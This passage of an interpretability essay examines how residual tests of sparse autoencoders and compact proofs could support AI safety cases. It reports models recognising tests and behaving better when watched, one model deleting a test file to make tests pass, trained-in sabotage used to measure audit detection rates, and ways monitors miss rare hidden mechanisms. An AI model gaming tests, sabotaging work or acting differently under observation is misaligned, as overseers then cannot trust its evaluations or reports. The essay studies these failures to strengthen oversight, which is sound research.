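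Suppose two runs start from unrelated directions and each moves towards the same true feature until its cosine with that feature is about 0.6. The cosine between the two learned directions is then only about $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, well below the 0.8 or 0.9 that these papers require for a match. A researcher who stopped both runs there would probably see similar residuals and few shared features. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on GPT-2 also had similar errors but very different shares of recurring features. Recurrence does not prove that a feature is correct, though, because two runs can share the same bias towards common features.

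### What can be said for sparse autoencoders

These controls are less damaging to SAEs than the headline scores suggest. A soft-frozen dictionary can still learn a good deal, because a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its initial direction can also reach a cosine of 0.6 with an unrelated feature. For comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* correctly calculates that such a dictionary almost certainly can't contain any given feature exactly, but a rough copy may be enough for probing and editing.

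The dictionaries with truly random directions did much worse at editing. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is only slightly better. At the other two sites, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and the controls came close mostly because none of the dictionaries edited well.

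Trained SAEs also explained significantly more variance than the controls in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in about two thirds of the probing and editing comparisons. When probing used five features instead of one, the gap at layer 12 widened from 0.03 to 0.05. The paper describes its results as "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs".

The strongest reply is that some features have a demonstrated role. Solinsky and Pakhomov also found plural-noun features in Pythia-70M, and removing them from the subject made the model more likely to choose a singular verb. They found similar features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They suggest that training gives activations a structure useful for producing language, rather than making them more regular. If so, an SAE can explain equal variance in trained and untrained networks and still find meaningful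 features in the trained one. The size of the residual then can't be evidence for those features, so the evidence has to come from interventions and the features' ordinary activity.

### The chance of noticing a rare mechanism

A test may also pass a false explanation because it had little chance of finding the fault. Suppose an SAE has an FVU of 0.10 on most inputs but completely misses a mechanism that is active on one input in 10,000, where its FVU is 1. If all inputs have the same variance, the average is

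$$0.9999 \times 0.10 + 0.0001 \times 1 = 0.10009$$

A report with three decimal places would give 0.100 with or without the fault.

The test data may not include any inputs that trigger the mechanism. If one input in 10,000 triggers it, the chance that $n$ random inputs include at least one such case is $1 - 0.9999^n$, which reaches 95% at about 30,000 inputs. The inputs need to be independent, so 30,000 tokens from a few dozen documents are not enough if the mechanism depends on the topic.

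Meeting one case is also not the same as noticing it. Suppose the FVU of individual inputs has a standard deviation of 0.05. Detecting the shift in the average with 80% power, in a one-sided test at the 5% level, would take

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.64+0.84)\times 0.05}{0.00009}\right)^2 \approx 1.9 \text{ million}$$

inputs, and the researcher would have to know in advance that the average should be exactly 0.10. Plotting every input is much more effective, because the missed case lies 18 standard deviations above the average.

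That works only if the fault is large where it occurs. If the mechanism raises an input's FVU from 0.10 to 0.15, the input is only one standard deviation above the average, and about 16% of ordinary inputs score at least that high if the values are normally distributed. The researcher would then need about seven cases for 80% power, which would take about 70,000 random inputs, and would also need a way to recognize those cases. Far fewer inputs are needed if the researcher can guess the trigger. If one in a hundred prompts written to activate the mechanism does so, 299 prompts give a 95% chance of activating it at least once.

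Many rare mechanisms together can still have little effect on the average. In the artificial data from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, about 35% of the features are active on fewer than one input in 10,000. Together they contribute about 0.15% of the variance, so missing all of them would raise a dictionary's FVU by only about 0.0015.

### Planting faults to measure power

How much a pass should reassure anyone depends on how often the test finds real faults. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that an explanation has a serious fault, and the test wrongly fails 5% of sound explanations. By Bayes' rule, a pass changes that 30% as follows:

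| Chance that the test finds a real fault | Chance of a fault after a pass |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 95% | 2% |

The researcher can estimate the first column by planting faults. One way is to fine-tune copies of a network so that each responds differently to some rare phrase, while keeping the explanation of the original network. Another is to delete known features from a dictionary or alter a step in a circuit hypothesis. Someone who doesn't know which copies have faults then runs all the residual tests on both altered and unaltered copies. The report should give the share of faults found, by type, size and frequency, and the share of unaltered copies that failed the tests.

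A moderate number of planted faults is enough to usefully estimate the tests' detection rate. If the tests find 45 out of 60, the estimated rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of roughly 63 to 84%. Finding 59 out of 59 would support a rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. These figures apply only to faults like the planted ones.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* did a small version of this with a program that adds four digits in a fixed order, testing 24 hypotheses that covered every possible order. Swapping the two digits in the first addition does not change the mechanism, and the loss stayed at about zero. Other changes raised the loss, and raised it more when the hypothesis got more of the steps wrong. The same study also planted the fault that cancels out on average, and causal scrubbing did not detect it at all, so the ordering results alone would make the method look too reliable.

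Researchers don't seem to have published comparable detection rates for tests of SAE residuals. Results on artificial data may also fail to carry over to real networks. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the best type of SAE recovered 99.9% of the features in artificial activations where every feature was equally common. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, partly random versions of that type were about as competitive as partly random versions of the other types. This is a reason to plant at least some of the faults in the network being explained, and to make some of them rare.

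## Which residual tests a mechanistic claim should pass before a safety argument relies on it

A test's detection rate matters most when someone plans to act on an explanation, for example by releasing a model because researchers looked inside it and found nothing dangerous. Developers can set out their reasons for such a decision in a safety case, which *Safety Cases* (2024) defines as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. The paper notes that six industries in the UK use the method. A safety case divides a main claim, such as "this coding assistant will not sabotage our software", into smaller claims and supports those with evidence. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt any step of this argument a defeater.

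So far, interpretability has been a small part of safety arguments. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, starts from the premise that a model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and the attempt succeeds. The evidence about attempts comes mainly from behavioural tests, monitoring during training, and experience with earlier models. Interpretability can add to this evidence, because an aim the model never reveals in a test might still be visible in its activations.

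Any explanation that leaves a residual is false in some details. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) borrow the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehoods" for useful simplifications that are not strictly true. They want safety cases to identify these and show that each one is "true enough" for the decision. They also want decision-makers to record what they don't understand and whether it matters. Residual tests are one way to show that an explanation of a network is true enough.

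### Presence, share and exclusivity

How accurate the explanation has to be depends on what the safety case claims. For example, a model may have evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize that it is being tested. If it behaves well only when it recognizes a test, good test results are weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, describes such a case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of Anthropic's existing tests, but in about 8% after researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations.

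A developer could make three different claims about such a mechanism:

| Claim | Example | What it requires of the residual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presence | The network has features for "this is a test", and they affect its behaviour | Almost nothing |
| Share | These features account for at least 80% of the difference between its behaviour in tests and in real use | Small on average, over a stated range of inputs |
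| Exclusivity | Nothing else in the network makes it behave differently in tests | Too small to matter on any input in the range |

Let $B(x)$ be a measure of the behaviour on input $x$, $M(x)$ the contribution of the mechanism, and $r(x)$ the residual:

$$B(x) = M(x) + r(x)$$

The presence claim is true if $M(x)$ is nonzero on the relevant inputs, whatever the residual $r$ is. An SAE that leaves 35% of the variance unexplained can still contain a real feature for evaluation awareness. The residual matters to this claim only if it suggests that the feature itself is an artefact, like the pairs of GPT-2 features that together reproduced PC1 but had no meaning separately.

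When a claim states what share of a behaviour a mechanism accounts for, the residual sets a ceiling on that share, such as the replacement score of 0.61 for the 18-layer model's graphs. Whether the share holds for other inputs also depends on how the residual varies across them. Suppose a mechanism accounts for 95% of a behaviour in prose and 20% in code. The average would be 87.5% on test data with 10% code, but 57.5% for a customer whose inputs are half code. If the residual did not vary with the type of input, the share would be about the same for the test data and the customer.

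An exclusivity claim covers every input in the range, so a single input on which something else produces the behaviour refutes it. If a second mechanism accounts for part of the residual, the claim is false even when the residual averages only 1%. A large unexplained residual could include a second mechanism that nobody has found.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) contains a possible example. During training, the model was told to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files, but it deleted a test file that its changes had broken. Anthropic examined the activations with an SAE and with an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe activations in words. On about 10% of the tokens, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned reasoning about a grader, though the model's own text never mentioned one. No SAE feature for such reasoning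 was active, and Anthropic suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned one.

The verbalizer can invent details, and Anthropic did not test whether the apparent reasoning affected the model's behavior. But if the descriptions were right, someone who inferred from the SAE that the model was not considering a grader would have been wrong. The rule-breaking features the SAE found would be just as real either way.

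Treating 8% as Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate in real use requires an exclusivity claim, namely that the model recognizes tests only through what was subtracted. If it can also recognize them in some other way, it might still have behaved better after the subtraction than it would in real use. Nanda's article describes the subtraction as only a partial fix, so 8% is better read as evidence that the original 0% was too low.

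### The tests to require

Published work supplies most of the individual tests, but their authors mostly proposed them for judging explanations in general. This table assigns them to the three claims:

| Claim | Test | Limit to set beforehand | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presence | The feature is active in unaltered runs when the thing it represents is present | Lowest acceptable separation between matched inputs | Required by Solinsky and Pakhomov |
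| Presence | Changing the feature does more than changing other active features by the same amount | Lowest acceptable ratio | Control used in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* |
| Presence | The same search does worse on an untrained network | Smallest acceptable gap | Proposed in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* |
| Share | The mechanism reproduces the behaviour under more than one kind of ablation | Lowest acceptable share | Practice in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* |
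| Share | It does so in every group of inputs named in advance | Lowest acceptable share in any group | Zhang and colleagues, for right and wrong answers; other groups are an extension |
| Share | A simple predictor can't tell where the residual will be large | Largest acceptable difference on new inputs | Adapted from regression |
| Exclusivity | Little of the behaviour remains after ablating the mechanism, alone or with large random sets of other parts | Largest acceptable remainder | Adapted from Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues and from Kramár and colleagues |
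| Exclusivity | Copying the SAE's errors between inputs doesn't carry the behaviour with them | Largest acceptable effect | No published requirement |
| Exclusivity | A search for the worst inputs finds no large residual | Largest acceptable residual | Proposed by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso |
| Exclusivity | The tests find second mechanisms that someone has planted | Lowest acceptable detection rate | No published requirement |

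The assignment of tests to claims and the consequences of failure described below are suggestions with no published source. The tests are cumulative, so an exclusivity claim should pass all ten. Someone who claims that a mechanism is the only one behind a behaviour needs to show first that it exists and that it accounts for most of the behaviour.

The safety case should determine how large a residual effect is acceptable. Suppose a developer can accept misbehaviour on up to 5% of tasks and measures a rate of 3% in tests with evaluation awareness suppressed. The argument fails if other forms of test recognition hide more than 2 further percentage points of misbehaviour, so the whole confidence interval for this remaining effect should lie below 2 points.

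The effect of a failed test on the safety case should depend on the claim. If a presence claim fails, the developer should withdraw it along with everything inferred from it. A partial exception is a feature that reliably tracks something in unaltered runs but has no effect when researchers change it. Such a feature may still be useful as a warning signal, but it can't support any argument about what suppressing it would do.

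When a share claim fails, the developer can often fix it by lowering the figure or narrowing the range of inputs. The safety case then needs other evidence for whatever the narrower claim no longer covers. The developer should also confirm the narrower claim on fresh data.

If an exclusivity claim fails a residual test, weakening it to "almost nothing else does this" isn't enough, because the exception could be the dangerous case. The developer should remove the claim and check whether the main conclusion still follows. Sometimes the developer can replace it with a bounded claim, such as "on English coding tasks, no other mechanism changes the rate by more than 1 point on average", but this is a share claim and doesn't rule out a rare trigger.

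### A specimen report

The following example shows how such a report might look. Model X and all of the numbers are invented.

The developer wants to know how often Model X takes forbidden shortcuts in real work. It does so on 1% of tasks in obvious tests and on 6% of tasks reconstructed from real use, which are expensive to make. The developer has found a group of SAE features for evaluation awareness, and suppressing them in the obvious tests raises the rate to 5.3%. The features therefore account for 4.3 percentage points of the 5-point gap between the two rates, or 86%.

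The developer wants to run future tests with these features suppressed and treat the results as estimates for real use. The safety case still holds if those estimates are too low by up to 1 point. Each condition has 40,000 tasks, 84% of them in English. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, calculated as if the 5-point gap were exact.

| Claim | Test | Limit | Invented result | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
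| Presence | Chance that the features rank an obvious test above a matched real task | At least 0.90 | 0.96 | Pass |
| Presence | The same for the best features in an untrained copy | At least 0.20 lower | 0.71 | Pass |
| Presence | Effect of suppression, against the largest effect from 20 other groups of active features | At least 3 times as large | 4.3 points against 0.5 | Pass |
| Share | Share of the gap, all tasks | Above 75% | 86% (80 to 92%) | Pass |
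| Share | The same, with features set to their average instead of zero | Above 75% | 83% (77 to 89%) | Pass |
| Share | Share of the gap, English | Above 75% | 92% (85 to 99%) | Pass |
| Share | Share of the gap, other languages | Above 75% | 55% (40 to 70%) | Fail |
| Share | Residual on the fifth of new tasks where a simple predictor expects most, minus the rest | At most 1 point | 1.5 points | Fail |
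| Exclusivity | Remaining gap, English | Below 1 point | 0.4 (0.0 to 0.8) | Pass |
| Exclusivity | Remaining gap, other languages | Below 1 point | 2.25 (1.5 to 3.0) | Fail |
| Exclusivity | Fall in the shortcut rate when SAE errors from obvious tests replace those in real tasks | Below 1 point | 0.2 in English, 1.8 in other languages | Fail |
| Exclusivity | Planted ways of recognizing tests that the residual tests found | Above 80% | 41 of 60, or 68% (56 to 79%) | Fail |

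The presence claim stands. The overall share of 86% also passes, but the safety case should not report it alone, because it combines 92% in English with 55% in other languages. For a customer who works mostly in Japanese, the estimate would be far worse than the average suggests.

Copying the SAE errors from one task to another helps locate the fault. In other languages, the copied errors carry over much of the remaining awareness, so the SAE has probably missed some features there. The developer could train a new SAE on more text in those languages and repeat the tests on new tasks.

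The developer should drop the exclusivity claim even for English. To measure the detection rate, colleagues trained 60 copies of Model X to recognize tests by an extra hidden cue, and the residual tests missed the cue in 19 copies. If there was a 30% chance beforehand that the real model used such a cue, and the residual tests have the 5% false-failure rate assumed earlier, the chance after a pass is still about one in eight.

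The safety case can therefore use suppressed tests as one estimate of the shortcut rate in English tasks, provided it has a separate check on real use. It can't rely on them at all for other languages. The report leaves out one required test, the search for worst inputs, and a reviewer should treat a missing test of an exclusivity claim as a failure.

### Compact proofs

Only a proof can rule out failures on inputs that nobody tested. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed a method for using an explanation of a model to prove a minimum accuracy for it. Wu and colleagues later used this method on permutation networks.

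The models are 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can run them all. The models' average accuracy is 99.92%.

The explanation is that the attention head reads mostly from the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 41 times as much attention as 47. The explanation leaves out the order of the numbers and a direct path from the last number to the output. When Gross and colleagues ablated the part of the attention calculation that depends on order, accuracy hardly changed.

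This residual is harmless by the usual standards, but a proof has to hold whatever values the unexplained parts take. Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as pessimal ablations, which set the unexplained parts to the values that hurt performance most. If the model still gives the right answer with those values, it also gives the right answer with the real ones.

How much this costs depends on how much of the network the proof checks directly. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, including these:

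| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate arithmetic operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst order | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
| Use the full explanation to avoid checking even those | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| The same, without a step that moves averages between terms | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ |
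| Approximate the direct path, with a crude limit on the error | 0.0003% | $2^{21}$ |

The second strategy works because, if one of these networks is right on certain simpler inputs made from the same numbers, it must also be right on the original input. The proof therefore takes about four million times less compute than running the network on every input, and its guarantee is weaker by under 5 percentage points. The proofs that take the least compute give much weaker guarantees. The last one covers only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, although the network is right on nearly all 16.8 million.

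The guarantee weakens because worst cases add up faster than typical ones. Suppose 100 unexplained parts each move the score up or down by 0.01, and the right answer leads by 0.5. If the directions are unrelated, the total change is typically about $0.01\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, which is too small to overturn the answer. But the proof fails if it can't rule out all the parts pushing the same way, because it must then allow for a total change of 1, which is larger than the lead.

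In deeper networks, the worst-case error can grow at every layer. If each layer adds an error of 0.01 and can at most double the error it receives, the upper bound after 18 layers is $0.01\,(2^{18}-1)$, or about 2,600, even though the actual error might never exceed 0.1.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem within a single layer. The calculation that sets the attention has one dominant direction, about 620 times as strong as the next, so approximating the whole calculation by that direction leaves a small error. But the calculation is a product of several matrices. When they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee became worthless.

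A known pattern in the residual can tighten the guarantee. Suppose a score is $f + g$, where $f = -y$, $g = y + z$, $y$ lies between 0 and 10, and $z$ is a small effect between −0.1 and 0.1 that averages zero. Taking the worst case of each term separately gives $-10 - 0.1 = -10.1$. This bound is far too low because it sets $y$ to 10 in one term and 0 in the other. If the proof first moves the average of $g$ for each $y$ into $f$, the two copies of $y$ cancel and the worst case is −0.1. This step raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

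A residual with no pattern is a good sign in a diagnostic plot but a problem for a proof. Gross and colleagues doubt that there is always a short explanation of why small errors don't build up in a network. They suggest estimating the typical case heuristically instead of bounding the worst case. That estimate would have to assume that the errors are mostly unrelated, so tests for structured residuals would be needed to support the assumption.

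The strength of the guarantee also measures how good the explanation is. Anyone can prove the exact accuracy by running every input, so a good explanation has to give a strong guarantee with a short proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for grading any mechanistic explanation on both accuracy and simplicity, and lists work by Wu and colleagues and by Louis Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as later examples. Among the 151 networks, those whose attention calculation was closer to a single direction tended to get stronger guarantees from proofs of the same type.

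For a safety case, a guaranteed average has the same weakness as a measured one. A minimum accuracy of 95.3% means the network could be wrong on up to 790,000 inputs, and all of them could contain the same trigger. An exclusivity claim needs a proof that covers every input in its range. It also needs a mathematical definition of the behaviour, which is easy to write for "outputs the largest number" but does not yet exist for "deceives the user".

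### How strict the standard should be

The hardest of these requirements would exclude every current explanation of a large model if applied literally. Researchers disagree about whether to try to meet them anyway.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues for near-complete explanations in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argues that a detailed understanding makes it much easier to tell which hypothesis is right when several fit a model's behaviour, including the hypothesis that the model is hiding its aims. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

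Gao would test descriptions of features by replacing the real activations with the ones the descriptions predict, then checking that the network performs as well as before. Gao would test circuits with causal scrubbing or something stricter. Gao reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests anyone can think of, so researchers must use weaker ones for now. Gao wants the field to reward rigour more, because otherwise a circuit that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than earlier circuits.

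Researchers have made progress on small networks. The hand-found circuit for the Mary and John task has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The team also replaces every other component with its average over all kinds of training text, not just prompts for the task. But these are new networks trained to have few connections. Gao guesses that the approach can be extended to existing models.

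A commenter on Gao's article replies that complete understanding may be unattainable, because answering even one question about a network with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere invalidates the answer. Weaker, informal arguments are unreliable in practice because of self-repair. Exclusivity claims face this difficulty, and describing the known mechanism in more detail doesn't remove it.

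By contrast, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind now judges methods by whether they help with a specific task. Nanda writes that the team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including its own. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress mostly by reconstruction error at a given sparsity. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the team never found a good answer to what a lower but still nonzero error means, or how low it would have to be.

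Testing predictions was more informative. One prediction, that classifiers built from a few SAE features would cope better with new kinds of data, was mostly false. SAEs were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as features for whether the model can recall facts about a particular person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness, they did no better than a simple direction calculated from contrasting prompts.

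In a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Nanda argued that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would still be valuable if other methods filled the gaps. He also said there was no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough for the robust guarantees some people want.

Other methods compensate for interpretability's misses only if they catch the cases it misses. If interpretability has an 81% chance (90% of 90%) of detecting a given dangerous concept, and behavioural tests independently detect 70% of dangerous models, together they miss $0.19 \times 0.30$, or about 6%. But if behavioural tests also miss every case that interpretability misses, together they miss 19%, the same as interpretability alone. This could happen with unusual inputs, such as the strangely spelled request for malware that error nodes made untraceable, because they are hard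 for an SAE to reconstruct and easy to leave out of a test set.

Nanda's criticism of reconstruction error seems right, but it applies to the overall size of the residual. Testing whether SAE errors carry evaluation awareness from one task to another would check a specific, falsifiable prediction of the kind the article recommends. Gao's standard, however, would exclude presence claims that are already useful. For example, the researchers who subtracted a direction from Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned, without explaining the rest of the network, that its test results were misleading.

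It therefore makes sense to judge presence claims by usefulness, with proper controls, and to reserve something close to Gao's standard for exclusivity claims. Safety cases can continue to do without exclusivity claims as long as behavioural tests remain informative. If models learn to recognize nearly every test, developers will have to rely more on what they can see inside the network, and a method that finds only some of the dangerous mechanisms will no longer be enough.

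### What developers and outside reviewers report

Anthropic's recent publications contain the most detailed examples of interpretability in safety assessments. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an SAE trained on one layer about two thirds of the way through the network. The researchers used it to search training transcripts for features related to deception, unsafe behaviour and similar concepts. They flagged transcripts on which such a feature was more active than on 99% of a comparison set, then reviewed the most worrying groups by hand.

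Several of the experiments include the controls that a presence claim needs. To study destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, the researchers strengthened or weakened particular directions and measured how often the model took such actions. They also compared the activity of those directions in unaltered transcripts with and without a destructive action. When they suppressed evaluation awareness, they also tried directions from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. These mostly had smaller effects.

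The card doesn't give the SAE's reconstruction error or number of features. This omission hardly matters for the claim that a feature was active during a particular action. It matters more when the SAE finds nothing, as in the episode with the deleted test file, because readers can't judge how likely the SAE was to contain the relevant feature. In the measurements of evaluation awareness, a direction calculated from contrasting prompts agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's descriptions, so at least one of the two must have missed or misidentified many cases.

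Later cards continue to make presence claims. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports interpretability evidence that the model is aware of breaking the rules when it takes certain reckless actions. This is evidence about the cause of the behaviour, but it doesn't put an upper bound on how often the model would act the same way without a signal of that awareness.

Anthropic comes closer to an exclusivity claim in its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Interpretability researchers had spent several person-weeks looking for problems in the model. Anthropic thinks it likely, though not certain, that they would have found misaligned goals that were active in many contexts. It does not think they would have found misbehaviour confined to contexts they didn't study. Anthropic also acknowledges that it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough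 to assess them definitively from those states alone.

The report supports its confidence with detection rates rather than residuals. Anthropic had tested its auditing methods on models that colleagues had deliberately made misaligned:

| Planted fault | Found | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quirks added by instructions to Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 7 of 10 | Not given |
| Subtle misalignment trained into Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 4 | Lesser concerns in all 4 unaltered models |
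| Sabotage trained into Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no training to hide it | 3 of 3 | None in 2 benign models |

In another exercise, human investigators found a flaw that colleagues had trained into a Claude Haiku 3.5 model and worked hard to hide.

Of the published work, these exercises come closest to giving the detection rates that an exclusivity claim needs, but they are small. Seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 89%, and three out of three shows only that the rate is probably above 37%. The models were also weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, and most of the exercises tested behavioural audits or a mixture of methods, so they don't show what interpretability would find by itself.

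Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argues that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without detection. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* identifies this as the most important claim in the report's argument. The claim is about what a model can do, so behavioural tests can support it without a complete account of the network. The following month, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the rated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. The reason was greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, not a finding from interpretability.

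In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI tests how well monitors can use the model's written reasoning and how far the model can control what it writes there. An explanation of this reasoning text also has residuals, because a model can leave out information that affected its answer. The SAE tests described here don't measure those residuals.

The evaluation organization METR and an internal Anthropic team reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report in 2025. Anthropic says both endorsed its risk assessment but questioned some of the arguments and evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines the part of the February 2026 risk report on whether models could automate research. The main evidence in that part was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, so the review had no mechanistic claim to test.

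*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from Simula in Norway, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It aims to judge how transparent and verifiable the documents are, without testing the models. Reviewers doing this kind of analysis could ask for residual figures without access to the network. For an SAE, the minimum would be the reconstruction error outside the dominant directions, the KL divergence on the type of transcript in question, and the share of planted features that the same procedure finds.
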